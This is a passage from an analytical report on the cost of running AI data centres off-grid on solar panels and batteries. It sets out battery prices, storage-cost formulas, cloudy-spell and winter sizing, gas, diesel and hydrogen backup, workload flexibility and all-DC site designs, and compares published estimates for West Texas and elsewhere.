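The $50 can be as low as $30 or as high as $100, mostly because the cost of grid connection varies. Ember considers this cost negligible for a battery at an existing solar plant or behind a customer's own meter. An off-grid data centre would also avoid it, though building in a remote place could offset part of the saving.

American buyers pay far more. In January 2026 the US government raised one of its duties on Chinese storage batteries from 7.5% to 25%, on top of other tariffs, according to *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026) from SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* gives domestic content rules as another reason that $125 does not apply in the United States.

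The long decline in battery prices stopped in 2026. Lithium carbonate, a raw material for the cells, more than doubled in price in six months. By March, Chinese manufacturers were quoting close to 0.4 yuan per watt-hour for cells (somewhat under $60 per kWh), and Energy-Storage.News' *Price jump* describes system prices rising in turn. In September, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) reported another round of increases.

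BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey puts the average price of a battery pack for all uses, including cars, at $117 per kWh. (The 2025 turnkey system also cost $117 per kWh, by coincidence.) BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reported a record low of $108 the year before. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives that earlier price as $111, which makes the increase 5%. Storage packs rose much more, by 23% to $89. Chinese packs averaged $88, European packs $130 and North American packs $145.

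Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to soaring demand for storage, American tariffs, a new Chinese tax on lithium-ion batteries and smaller Chinese tax rebates on exports. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou told Kothari that prices peaked in early 2026 and were clearly falling again. The increases Xiao reports from September suggest a less steady decline, at least for storage cells. BloombergNEF expects lower prices in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

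These increases matter less for a whole project than for a cell factory. ESS News' *Beyond the cell* estimates that cells and modules make up 25 to 45% of a project's cost. When cell prices rose by 15 to 30%, project costs in the United States, Germany and China therefore rose by less than 15%. The pack survey implies a similar rise. Storage packs became about $17 per kWh more expensive, and adding all of that to Ember's $125 gives $142 per kWh. A steady kilowatt with 17 kWh of storage would then cost an extra $289.

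Before the rebound, BloombergNEF forecast that by 2035 four-hour turnkey systems would cost $41 per kWh in China, $101 in Europe, and $108 in the United States for systems with Chinese cells. If the forecast is right, China's price advantage will outlast the present tariffs and shortages.

### The cost of storing a megawatt-hour

The levelised cost of storage converts a battery's purchase price into the cost of moving one megawatt-hour to another time. By convention it leaves out the electricity that charges the battery. For one kWh of capacity,

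$$LCOS = 1000 \times \frac{CRF \times C + O}{N\,\eta\,\bar{h}}$$

Here C is the installed price per kWh, O is the yearly running cost, N is the number of full cycles a year and η is again the round-trip efficiency. The last term, h̄, is the battery's average capacity over its life, as a share of its capacity when new. The factor of 1,000 converts kWh to MWh.

Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* (2025) gives a storage cost of $65 per MWh for a battery that costs $125 per kWh. Its assumptions include a 20-year life and 90% efficiency. The table shows how to reach that result with a 7% interest rate and three other inputs, chosen here for illustration.

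| Step | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| $125 per kWh over 20 years at 7%, one full cycle a day, no losses | $32 |
| 90% efficiency | $36 |
| 300 full cycles a year instead of 365 | $44 |
| Average capacity of 85% over the battery's life | $51 |
| Running costs of 2.5% of the purchase price a year | $65 |

Interest and repayment on a battery in perfect daily use thus make up only half of the $65. Other combinations of inputs would give the same total, but these are all plausible. In particular, the battery for the steady kilowatt delivers 13.2 of its 17 kWh on an average day, or about 280 full discharges a year. It is sized for winter nights, so it has spare capacity the rest of the year.

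Most of a battery's cost is the same however often it runs, so the cost per MWh depends heavily on the number of cycles. With 52 cycles a year instead of 300, it would be almost six times as high, at about $375. Batteries are therefore much cheaper per MWh for getting through every night than for getting through an occasional cloudy week.

The cost also depends on the battery's life and the interest rate. Replacing the battery after 13 years, as Newkirk and colleagues do, would raise the $65 to $79. Keeping the 20-year life but borrowing at 10% would raise it to $78. According to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026), BloombergNEF's benchmark for a four-hour battery project in 2025 is also $78, and BloombergNEF expects it to fall to $58 by 2035. The benchmark could differ from Ember's figure because it assumes higher interest, assumes a more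 expensive battery or includes the cost of charging power.

Ember found that longer battery lives, better efficiency and cheaper finance would have cut the cost of storage by 35% even if equipment had not become cheaper, according to pv magazine USA.

The $65 applies only to energy that passes through the battery. If the owner uses half of the solar output immediately and stores the other half, storage adds an average of about $33 per MWh. Ember adds this to a world average solar cost of $43 and arrives at $76 per MWh. That figure leaves out the energy that the battery wastes. The panels have to produce 0.56 MWh to deliver half a megawatt-hour from storage, and the extra generation brings the total to about $78.

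Storing about half the energy is roughly right for a steady load, since the battery supplied 55% of the energy on the average day. But the $76 doesn't include surplus panels for dull days. Balkan Green Energy News' *Solar power has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* (2025) reports Ember's caution that constant power all year requires more panels and storage.

### The cost of the whole supply

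With panels at $1,000 per kW and batteries at $125 per kWh, Ember's 6 kW and 17 kWh cost

$$6 \times \$1{,}000 + 17 \times \$125 = \$8{,}125$$

for each kilowatt of steady load, or $767 a year at 7% over 20 years. A kilowatt served 97% of the time uses 8.5 MWh a year, so the power costs about $90 per MWh. The panels account for $67 of this and the battery for $24, with rounding.

This estimate leaves out several costs. Panel maintenance at the American rate of $11 per kilowatt of AC capacity would add about $6 per MWh. Spreading the battery's price over 13 years instead of 20 would add another $6. These would bring the total to about $103 per MWh, almost the same as Ember's $104 for Las Vegas. The match is partly luck, because Ember's figures imply cheaper solar power and more expensive storage.

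Ageing panels are harder to allow for. If output falls 1.6% a year, as Seel and colleagues measure for whole projects, 6 kW of panels would produce only as much as 5 kW of new ones after about 11 years. That is just enough for an average day, with no surplus for bad ones. If the panels lose only 0.55% a year after the first year, as Newkirk and colleagues assume, they stay above that level for the full 20 years. An owner who expects the faster decline would have to install more panels at the start or add some later.

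The next table changes one input at a time to half or one and a half times its original value. Each result is the cost per MWh, again excluding maintenance and battery replacement.

| Input | Half | Original | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery price, $125 per kWh | $78 | $90 | $102 |
| Interest rate, 7% | $67 | $90 | $116 |
| Panel price, $1,000 per kW | $57 | $90 | $124 |

The panel price affects the cost of power most, because panels make up almost three-quarters of the purchase price. A 10% change in the panel price shifts the cost of power by 7.4%, while the same change in the battery price shifts it by 2.6%. The effect of the interest rate lies between the two.

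A turnkey battery system cost around $275 per kWh before prices fell 40% in 2024. At that price, the battery would have made up a larger share of the total cost, 44%. The fall to $165 would have cut the cost of power in this example by about 18%, compared with the 22% fall Ember found over the same year.

The ranking also changes when each input is varied by as much as it actually differs between places. Adding $50 for installation to the American turnkey price gives $269 per kWh, while Dardour and colleagues put four-hour batteries in China at less than $70. That difference changes the cost of electricity by about $38 per MWh. The world average price of a new solar plant was $667 per kW in 2025, and the American average was $1,220 per kW of panels in 2024, which makes a difference of about $37 per MWh. Borrowing at 10% instead of 5% adds about $36. For a developer choosing between countries,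 battery prices, solar prices and interest rates are therefore about equally important.

At the world average prices of 2025, $667 per kW for panels and $140 per kWh for batteries, the same system costs $6,382 per kilowatt of steady power, or $71 per MWh. At American prices, it costs $11,893, or $132 per MWh. The American figure would rise to $168 per MWh with the battery price of $458 per kWh that Seel and colleagues report for American batteries built alongside solar plants in 2024. However, most American plants have trackers, so a developer there could meet the same load with less than 6 kW of panels.

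Dardour and colleagues find that the installed cost of solar plants fell by about 6% in 2025, but the cost of their electricity did not fall, mainly because capital became more expensive. They attribute 56% of the variation in financing costs to conditions in the country, such as inflation and sovereign risk, and 24% to the choice of technology. Borrowing is expensive in some very sunny countries. Raising the interest rate from 7% to 10% adds $22 per MWh to the cost of the steady kilowatt, as much as buying two more kilowatts of panels.

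## Cloudy weeks, winters and the last few percent of hours

With 6 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries for each kilowatt of load, a data centre can run through a clear winter night but not through a week of heavy cloud. This is why, in Ember's model, the same system does much better in Muscat than in Birmingham. The closer a site is to 100% of hours, the more each further hour costs, because the equipment needed for a rare cloudy week sits unused for most of the year.

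### A battery that rarely discharges

A battery priced at $125 per kWh costs about $15 a year per kWh of capacity, however often the owner uses it. The table extends the earlier storage-cost calculation to batteries that rarely discharge.

| Full discharges a year | Cost per MWh delivered |
|---|---|
| 300 | $65 |
| 52 | $375 |
| 10 | $1,950 |
| 3 | $6,500 |
| 1 | $19,500 |

At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 earns about $2,090 for each MWh that it and its cooling use. Each extra kilowatt-hour of battery storage therefore has to empty nine or ten times a year to be worth buying. Three or four dark weeks a year are not enough, because a reserve battery can discharge only once in each, with no surplus power to refill it until the sun returns.

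### When more panels beat more storage

If thick cloud cut output to 40% of its usual level, 6 kW of panels that normally run at a capacity factor of 21.2% would produce about 12 kWh a day. A steady 1 kW load needs about 25 kWh a day, including battery losses, so the site would be short by about 13 kWh a day.

Storing that energy costs $1,625 for each day of the spell. The owner could instead buy another 6.5 kW of panels for $6,500, which would meet the load at 40% output for as long as the cloud lasted. Batteries are cheaper only for spells shorter than four days. A five-day reserve of batteries would cost $8,125, which happens to be the cost of the whole original supply.

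An extra kilowatt of panels contributes on every day of the spell, while an extra kilowatt-hour of storage contributes once. Ignoring losses, panels are cheaper when the spell lasts longer than

$$D = \frac{p}{24\,CF_d\,b}$$

days, where p is the price of a kilowatt of panels, b is the price of a kilowatt-hour of batteries and CF_d is the panels' capacity factor during the spell. The next table compares the prices above with the higher American battery prices that Newkirk and colleagues use, which work out at $904 per kilowatt of panels and $280 per kWh of batteries.

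| Output during the spell, as a share of normal | Break-even at $1,000 and $125 | Break-even at $904 and $280 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 days | 1.1 days |
| 40% | 3.9 days | 1.6 days |
| 20% | 7.9 days | 3.2 days |
| 10% | 15.7 days | 6.4 days |

So batteries are better for short, very dark spells, and panels are better for long, dull ones. The cost of replacing batteries tips the comparison a little further towards panels. If batteries last 13 years and panels last 20, the break-even falls from 3.9 days to about three.

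Winter is the extreme case of a long, dull spell. In December 2025, the American solar fleet's capacity factor was 55% of its average for the year. At that output, 6 kW of panels would fall short by nearly 9 kWh a day, or about 270 kWh over the month. Batteries to store that much energy from autumn would cost about $34,000, while 3.2 kW of extra panels would make up the shortfall for $3,200. The extra panels would increase the amount of power wasted in summer, when the site already has more than it can use.

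### A model of the continental United States

In real weather, dark spells vary in length and severity, so finding the cheapest combination of panels and batteries takes a simulation. Newkirk and colleagues divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and designed a power supply for a data centre of 100,000 accelerators in the middle of each. Their model calculates the hourly output of panels with trackers. This power goes first to the computers and cooling, then to the battery, and any excess is discarded. A search program looks for the cheapest combination that meets the full load in at least 99% of hours.

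The system has to pass that test when it is worn as well as when it is new, so the search checks four years of its life: year 1; year 13, when the batteries are weakest; year 14, when they have just been replaced; and year 25, when the panels are weakest.

The batteries age slowly, losing an average of 11% of their capacity by the 13th year, about half from the passage of time and half from use. A battery big enough for bad weather is used lightly on ordinary days. It never charges or discharges more than about a fifth of its capacity in an hour, and it sits full for more than a quarter of the year. Replacing the whole battery after 13 years is therefore a cautious assumption. Adding new modules to make up for the lost capacity instead would cut the cost of power by about 8%.

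One of their designs, for a site in southern California with 50,000 accelerators, has 447 MW of panels and 1,056 MWh of batteries. The computers would draw about 46 MW on average, and cooling would raise the load to around 50 MW. The design therefore has roughly 9 kW of panels and 21 kWh of batteries for each kilowatt of load. Per kilowatt, it has 50% more panel capacity than Ember's system but only 25% more storage, even though its panels follow the sun. The battery could run the site for less than a day, so in bad weather the site depends mainly on its extra panels.

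Most of the solar panels' output goes to waste in summer. In a sample week in Albuquerque, peak generation is about eight times the load, and the battery fills within the first few hours of sunshine.

Near the cheapest design, swapping some panels for batteries, or the reverse, barely changes the total cost. When Newkirk and colleagues ran the search 24 times at each of 14 sites, the cost typically varied by about 1%, while the amount of solar varied by 5% and the amount of storage by 7%. A developer who gets a good price on either panels or batteries can therefore buy more of that one and less of the other.

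The wiring matters more, because panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), and a site that never converts to alternating current (AC) loses less energy and needs no inverters. Roughly 90% of the panels' output can reach the computers in an all-DC design, compared with 83% in an AC one. The all-DC design cuts the cost of power by an average of 18%, with about half the saving from lower losses and half from equipment the site no longer needs. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, the cost falls from 33 to 27 cents per kWh. But some of the DC protection equipment is not yet on the market, and Newkirk and colleagues expect the first sites to capture only part of the saving.

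All these costs are well above the $90 per MWh for the steady kilowatt. The 99% standard explains some of the difference, and the price of batteries explains more. The battery for the Californian site costs $295 million at $280 per kWh, but would cost $132 million at $125 per kWh. The higher price is realistic for an American buyer because it is close to the $269 per kWh that an American turnkey system costs with installation.

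### The worst five days

Across the country, power from the all-DC system costs from 15 cents per kWh in the most reliably sunny places to $1.10 on Washington's Olympic Peninsula. Annual sunshine does not reliably predict a site's cost. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California. Both average about 5 kWh of sunlight per square metre per day over the year, but power costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the Californian one.

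The difference lies in the worst five days of the year, when the Californian site gets far less sun. The system's cost follows that five-day minimum much more closely than it follows annual sunshine. Two sites with equal annual sunshine are worth about the same for a solar plant that sells to the grid, but a developer who used capacity factor to choose between them for an off-grid data centre could pay almost three times too much.

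Because a few days matter so much, the choice of weather data matters too. Newkirk and colleagues use a "typical meteorological year" for each site, which weather services assemble from months that were close to normal. That method tends to leave out the worst cloudy stretches. To measure the effect, they redesigned the system for every actual year from 2010 to 2023 at 28 sites, two in each American climate zone. The average cost over those years was higher than the typical-year cost by a median of 4.5%.

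Most years were close to the typical one, and a few bad years account for nearly all of the gap. In some of those years, reaching 99% required a system that cost over 20 cents per kWh more. So 4.5% is a fair correction to an average, but it does not ensure that a particular site will reach 99% every year. A system built for typical weather will miss that target in a bad year, and one built for the worst year on record may cost far more than 4.5% extra. Ember's availability figures avoid this problem because Ember ran one fixed system through 19 years of real weather.

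### How much another nine can buy

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, the second nine is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and the third about 2 cents. Working out how much equipment each amount would buy shows why Newkirk and colleagues find the second nine worth buying almost everywhere and the third nowhere.

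For a steady kilowatt, 20 cents per kWh comes to about $1,750 a year. At 7% over 20 years, that would repay about $18,600 of extra panels and batteries, more than twice the price of the $8,125 supply. Few places have weather bad enough to require that much extra equipment.

It is worth spending only about $1,860 to raise availability from 99% to 99.9%. That would buy 15 kWh of batteries at $125 per kWh, or less than 7 kWh at $280, and neither would last a day. The same money could instead buy about 2 kW of panels, but they would help little if the remaining hours without power are the darkest of the year. The higher rents of October 2026 would raise the budget by 14%, to about $2,100, which is still too little for a site whose worst weather lasts five days.

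These calculations include only chip rent. A company that owes its customers compensation for interruptions, or that loses a day's progress whenever a training run stops, could reasonably pay more. It might still not spend the money on panels and batteries, because some other power sources cover rare shortfalls far more cheaply.

### Burning gas for a tenth of the energy

A generator's purchase cost depends on how many kilowatts it can deliver, and it needs fuel only when it runs. Covering a week of cloud therefore takes more fuel than covering an hour, but no more generators. A battery's cost depends mostly on how much energy it stores, so generators complement batteries well by covering long cloudy periods.

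Newkirk and colleagues put the price of a gas turbine derived from a jet engine at $1,510 per kilowatt in a large plant, plus $35 a year for fixed maintenance. Owning the turbine costs about $20 per MWh when spread over all the energy that a steady one-kilowatt load uses. At their Colorado gas price of $7.70 per million British thermal units, running it costs close to $100 for each MWh it produces. If the turbine supplies a tenth of the load's energy, running it adds about $10, for a total of about $30 per MWh of load. The same money would buy 22 kWh of batteries, enough to run the load for 22 hours on one charge.

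Baranko, Campbell and colleagues made this combination well known with their December 2024 report *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, which modelled thousands of off-grid systems with solar panels, batteries and gas generators. In their summary for North American Clean Energy, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, they conclude that a system with 90% solar energy costs $23 per MWh more than one that runs only on gas, while a system with 44% solar costs nearly the same. A likely reason is that panels can supply about 45% of a steady load directly during the day, so a site that uses no more solar than that needs very little storage.

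Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, considers the version with 90% solar and 10% gas. He argues for the gas mainly because it saves a great deal of money on batteries. The areas on his site plan, which he takes from Baranko and colleagues, are consistent with that. For a data centre that draws 500 MW, the panels cover 19.7 square miles, the batteries 0.12 and the gas plant 0.04. At the land use that Newkirk and colleagues assume, 19.7 square miles would hold about 3 GW of panels, or 6 kW for each kilowatt of load. The owner therefore still has to overbuild the panels, but by less than would be needed without the gas.

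In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data centre that ran this way. He expects the difficulties to come from coordinating roughly five million panels with batteries and turbines, and he thinks the software to do this does not yet exist. He proposes building up from a 1 MW site to 10 MW and then 100 MW, deliberately causing failures at each size. He also suggests starting with cryptocurrency miners instead of AI computers, because interrupting them would matter less.

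A generator also makes the step from 99% to 99.9% of hours worthwhile. Newkirk and colleagues price diesel generators at $800 per kilowatt, or about 0.9 cents per kWh of load. Even at $300 per MWh, diesel for this step would add less than 0.3 cents. The total is well below the 2 cents that the step is worth, even if the owner buys 30% more generator capacity to cover peaks in demand. Panels and batteries should therefore cover around 99% of hours, with a generator for the rest if the owner wants more.

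Air-quality rules also favour using solar and batteries for nearly all hours and generators for the rest. Newkirk and colleagues note that American regulators typically let backup generators run for 200 to 500 hours a year. A site with 99% solar availability would need its generators for up to 88 hours, well within the limit. A site with 90% availability would need them for up to 876 hours, so the generators would need a permit as a main source of power.

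### Hydrogen and wind

An owner who wants to avoid fossil fuel can use surplus solar power to make hydrogen. Electrolysers split water in summer, an underground salt cavern stores the hydrogen, and fuel cells turn it back into electricity in winter. The conversion equipment is expensive, and the round trip typically loses more than half the energy. But the surplus would otherwise go unused, and enlarging the cavern costs far less than adding batteries to store the same amount of energy.

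*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that adding hydrogen to a 1 GW AI data centre would save $1.1 billion a year compared with solar and batteries alone. That is about $126 per MWh, more than the $104 per MWh that Ember calculates as the total cost of power at 97% availability in Las Vegas. The solar-and-battery system must therefore be very expensive, which would make sense if it had to supply the load through almost any weather. An owner who accepts 99% availability, or who burns some gas, would save much less by adding hydrogen. The site also has to be near salt formations suitable for storing the hydrogen.

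In the far north, adding panels is no longer a practical way to cover winter demand because there is so little daylight. Wind fills part of the gap, since it tends to blow hardest there in winter. LUT University in Finland (2026) modelled an off-grid 1 GW load powered by wind, solar and batteries, with a biogas plant as backup, according to TaiyangNews' *LUT Study*. The modelled site needs about seven times as much wind and solar capacity as its load, and its power costs €103 to €121 per MWh.

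Even that much capacity does not remove the need for backup, because long periods without wind or sun still occur. The LUT researchers conclude that the backup plant must be large enough to run the whole data centre.

In the LUT study, power at the best site costs about €100 per MWh if the load runs for all 8,760 hours of the year and less than €80 if it runs for 8,000, according to pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds*. For each megawatt of load, that comes to €876,000 a year for all hours and less than €640,000 for 8,000 hours. The last 760 hours therefore cost at least €236,000, or about €310 per MWh, three times the full-year average.

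At €310 per MWh, or about $0.36 per kWh, ordinary industry would have a good reason to shut down for a month. But an H100 earns $1.83 per kWh even at the older index price, so power for the last 9% of hours in Finland, though expensive, is worth buying for chips that would otherwise stand idle.

### Slowing or moving the work

The remaining option is to use less power when the weather is bad. LUT University estimates that about 10% flexibility in demand, if well timed, would cut the yearly cost of power by 15 to 24%. The cost of that flexibility to the owner depends on whether the chips have idle time.

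A site whose chips are busy around the clock has no spare hours to make up lost work. If it postpones a job from a cloudy Tuesday to a sunny Friday, the job displaces other work on Friday, and the owner loses as much computing as in a power cut. A site whose chips are busy only 80% of the time can postpone work without losing any computing, as long as its customers can wait.

*Powering Flexible Data Centers with Off-Grid Renewable Hybrid Power Plants*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, divides computing into firm work that cannot be delayed, work that can move within a day, work that can move within a week, and work that runs only when there is spare power. Work that can move within a day could wait until morning, reducing the battery capacity needed overnight. Reducing the capacity needed for five cloudy days would require work that can wait a week or has no deadline.

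Field trials have so far covered much shorter periods. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, where software cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during peak grid demand, while the jobs kept to their agreed standards of service. That saves 0.75 kWh for each kilowatt of load. The five-day spell in the earlier example leaves a site about 65 kWh short, and covering that shortfall would take a much deeper and longer slowdown.

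Such a slowdown may still be the cheapest choice. If the site ran at roughly half power for the five days, it would lose computing worth about $136 per kilowatt at October's rent. The 6.5 kW of panels that would prevent the loss cost $614 a year, so they pay for themselves only where such spells occur at least five times a year. The true loss is probably smaller, because cutting a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller proportion.

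The usual measure of availability understates this result because it counts partly powered hours as failures. A single five-day slowdown adds 120 failed hours and takes availability below 99%, even though the site loses only about 0.7% of its computing for the year. Newkirk and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which assume a load that never responds to the weather, and they expect sites with some flexibility to do better.

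Even a battery too small to outlast the cloudy weather gives operators hours to save their work, stop the least valuable jobs or send some to another site. Moving jobs only helps if the other site has idle chips, and at the rents of late 2026 an owner would rarely keep many in reserve. Large training runs are also hard to move or divide because their chips constantly exchange data over very fast local links. Queries are easier to send elsewhere, provided the answer still reaches the user in time.

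## Solar and batteries against gas and the grid

Published estimates for round-the-clock solar power in the United States range from about $100 to more than $300 per MWh. Two estimates for West Texas are $130 and $270, and most of the difference comes from how much bad weather each system can keep running through. Published costs for gas are much lower, but they also leave out some of what a data centre needs.

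### S&P's West Texas case

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares two ways to power a hypothetical 627 MW data centre in West Texas from 2028. One is a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. The other combines 2,705 MW of solar panels that track the sun, at a capacity factor of 28.4%, with a 903 MW battery that stores 9,030 MWh, or ten hours at full power.

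| | Solar and batteries | Combined-cycle gas |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment price per kW | $1,118 for panels, $2,103 for batteries | $2,293 |
| Purchase price | $4.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Cost over 20 years | $6.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Cost per MWh | $130 | $61 |

S&P assumes that all the solar power passes through the battery, which returns 80% of it. The panels would supply an average of 2,705 × 0.284 × 0.80 = 615 MW, or 98% of the load. The assumption overstates the losses, because a real site would use nearly half of the power directly. If 55% of the load's energy came from the battery, the site would need about 9% fewer panels.

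The 20-year totals also imply an interest rate of about 9.5%. Dividing $6.2 billion by $130 per MWh gives 47.7 million MWh of discounted energy, or about 8.85 times the 5.39 million MWh that an average of 615 MW supplies in a year. Discounting 20 years of output at about 9.5% gives the same multiple. At 7%, the solar system would cost about $113 per MWh and the gas plant $56, narrowing the gap from $69 to $57. A lower rate helps solar more because nearly all of its cost comes at the start, while fuel and other running costs make up about half the cost of gas power.

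S&P warns that it sized the solar system on average values. The system will not fully power the data centre through several days of weak sun, or when snow stays on the panels. A full battery could run the site for about 14 hours. The $130 figure is therefore for a supply that works on ordinary days, and S&P does not estimate how many hours a year it would fall short.

### Other estimates of firm solar

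*Catalyzing competitiveness*, a report from McKinsey's research institute, models a 250 MW solar plant with batteries in several countries. At 95% reliability, the power costs $110 per MWh in Texas and $50 in Inner Mongolia, which has similar sunshine. In *24/7 renewables*, written for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) calculated $113 per MWh for a site in Las Vegas. Ember calculated $104 for the same city using world average prices.

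| Estimate | Availability | Panels per kW, batteries per kWh | Interest | What it includes | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, West Texas | Average days | $1,118, $210 | About 9.5%, implied | Running costs, but no battery replacement or tax credits | $130 |
| McKinsey, Texas | 95% | – | – | Panels, batteries and tariffs | $110 |
| McKinsey, Inner Mongolia | 95% | – | – | Panels and batteries | $50 |
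| Dardour and colleagues, Las Vegas | 95% of energy | – | – | Panels and batteries at 2025 costs | $113 |
| Dardour and colleagues, Al Dhafra | Constant 1 GW | $5.94 billion in all | 5% | One real project | $70 |
| Newkirk and colleagues, West Texas, all DC | 99% of hours | $1,000, $256 | 7% | Battery replacement, land and wiring to the chips | $270 |
| Newkirk and colleagues, West Texas, AC | 99% of hours | $1,255, $256 | 7% | The same | $330 |

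Dashes mark prices and rates that do not appear alongside the estimate. For Newkirk and colleagues, the table shows the prices that fit their published cost breakdown. Their list of inputs gives slightly different prices for the all-DC design ($904 per kW and $280 per kWh), but the total for a whole site is nearly the same.

The 95% in Dardour and colleagues' estimate is a share of the year's energy, so an hour in which the system meets 80% of the load counts as 80% served. Newkirk and colleagues count that hour as a failure. A system that supplies 95% of the energy may therefore meet the full load in fewer than 95% of hours. McKinsey's result is close to Dardour and colleagues', but the two may not be fully independent, since both call the extra cost of reliable power a "firming premium" and set the same 95% target.

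In Las Vegas, solar power without firming costs $43.50 per MWh, according to Dardour and colleagues. Firming adds $40.40 for batteries and $29.30 for surplus panels. A plant that starts with 100 MW of panels needs another 62 MW of panels and 592 MWh of batteries. The researchers expect the total cost to fall to $77 per MWh by 2030 and $59 by 2035, but describe this as technical potential, since costs in the United States have recently stopped falling or even risen.

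### Why the same region costs $130 or $270

Newkirk and colleagues tested how each of their assumptions affects the cost of power at a site in south-eastern Colorado. Power from the all-DC design costs $288 per MWh there, close to the $270 in West Texas, so the percentage changes should be roughly the same in West Texas. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time to match S&P's.

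| Change to the all-DC design | Approximate effect on $270 |
|---|---|
| Batteries at $210 per kWh | –$20 |
| No battery replacement after 13 years | –$21 |
| Battery efficiency of 80% instead of 90% | +$14 |
| Interest of 9.5% instead of 7% | +$52 |

Together, these changes would make Newkirk and colleagues' power more expensive, at about $295 per MWh. The efficiency figure is the least certain, because they tested nothing below 85%. Inflation widens the gap further, because Newkirk and colleagues use 2022 dollars while S&P uses 2028 dollars. At 3% inflation a year, $270 in 2022 equals about $322 in 2028.

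The remaining difference is the size of the system. S&P's system has 14 kWh of batteries and 4.3 kW of panels per kilowatt of load, or about 5.6 kW of panels if the 4.3 kW is an AC rating. Newkirk and colleagues do not give the size of their West Texas system, but their southern California system has 9 kW of panels and 21 kWh of batteries per kilowatt of load. At their prices, it would produce power for about $185 per MWh. With the same ratio of panels to batteries, the West Texas system's power would cost $270 per MWh if it had about 13 kW of panels and 30 kWh of batteries per kilowatt of load, more than twice as much of each as S&P's.

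At Newkirk and colleagues' prices and interest rate, a system of S&P's size would cost about $120 per MWh. The two studies therefore use roughly similar costs for solar equipment but differ on how much of it a data centre needs, because one sizes the system for an average day and the other for the worst week of a typical year.

Dardour and colleagues modelled 252 Chinese solar plants that opened in 2024. The cheapest power in the sample costs $30 per MWh at 90% reliability, $34 at 95%, $37 at 97% and $46 at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% adds 35% to the cost even at the best sites. The same increase would raise McKinsey's $110 for Texas to about $150. West Texas probably has worse cloudy spells than the best Chinese sites, which would push the figure higher.

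### Running the whole site on direct current

In West Texas, the all-DC design saves $60 per MWh by avoiding the conversions to AC and back that a conventional site makes.

In Newkirk and colleagues' AC design, inverters turn the panels' DC into AC, and transformers raise it to 34,500 volts to carry it across the site. Other transformers lower it to 480 volts at the data hall, and each server converts it back to DC. The all-DC design replaces the inverters and transformers with electronic converters, which raise the panels' 1,500 volts to 20,000 (±10,000 volts relative to ground) to cross the site, then lower it to 800 at the hall. The server's power supply lowers it again to 48 volts. Both designs use high voltage across the site because it carries the same power with less current, which allows thinner cables and wastes less energy as heat.

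(McKinsey calls its design "direct current-coupled", but that means only that the battery charges before the power reaches an inverter. Newkirk and colleagues' AC design also connects most of its batteries this way.)

The average saving across the United States is 18%, or about $90 per MWh. Better efficiency alone saves 7.9% of the cost. Leaving out equipment the site no longer needs, worth about $253 per kilowatt of panels, saves another 7.5 to 9.3%. The rest comes from needing fewer panels and batteries. The saving is usually larger in cloudy places, where a heavily overbuilt system has to supply every lost kilowatt-hour.

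Losses between the battery and the load affect total cost the most. Improving efficiency there by one percentage point cuts the total cost by 0.7 to 0.9%, two to four times as much as the same improvement in charging. On most days the panels produce more power than the site needs, so a charging loss wastes energy that might have gone unused anyway. A discharge loss shortens the time the battery can power the site when there is little sun, so the owner has to buy a bigger battery.

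The advantage of DC would disappear only if the DC version of the solar plant's supporting equipment, including its converters and wiring, cost 1.6 to 2 times as much as Newkirk and colleagues assume.

Equipment availability is the bigger problem. AC drops to zero 120 times a second on the American grid, which helps a circuit breaker stop the current. DC never drops to zero, so a fault is much harder to interrupt. The DC breakers now on sale can interrupt about 2,500 amps, which at 800 volts is 2 MW. Newkirk and colleagues therefore divide each 30 MW data hall into blocks of about 2 MW.

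Design standards are also unfinished, most electricians and engineers have trained on AC, and nobody has measured how a complete system performs at more than 100 MW. Pilot data centres in the United States, Japan and Europe have run on DC, and Nvidia published an 800-volt DC design for AI data centres in October 2025. These should help create a market for DC equipment inside the building, but the high-voltage network between the panels and the data halls is a separate problem. A developer who needs a site in two years might reasonably budget for AC and treat any saving from DC as a bonus.

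### What gas power really costs

Gas estimates vary almost as widely as solar ones. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compares a grid connection with nine kinds of on-site power for AI data centres. A combined-cycle plant produces power for $47 per MWh, but the site's total cost is about $114 per MWh. That total includes standby charges, which a utility bills for keeping backup power ready for a customer that generates its own.

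| Supply | Conditions | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, Curcio | Production only | $47 |
| Gas, S&P Global | 627 MW plant in West Texas, no backup | $61 |
| Gas, Dardour and colleagues | New American combined-cycle plants | $102 |
| Gas, Curcio | Complete site | $114 |
| Gas, Newkirk and colleagues | Colorado, 500,000 accelerators, diesel backup | $143 |
| Gas, Newkirk and colleagues | Colorado, 100,000 accelerators, diesel backup | $173 |
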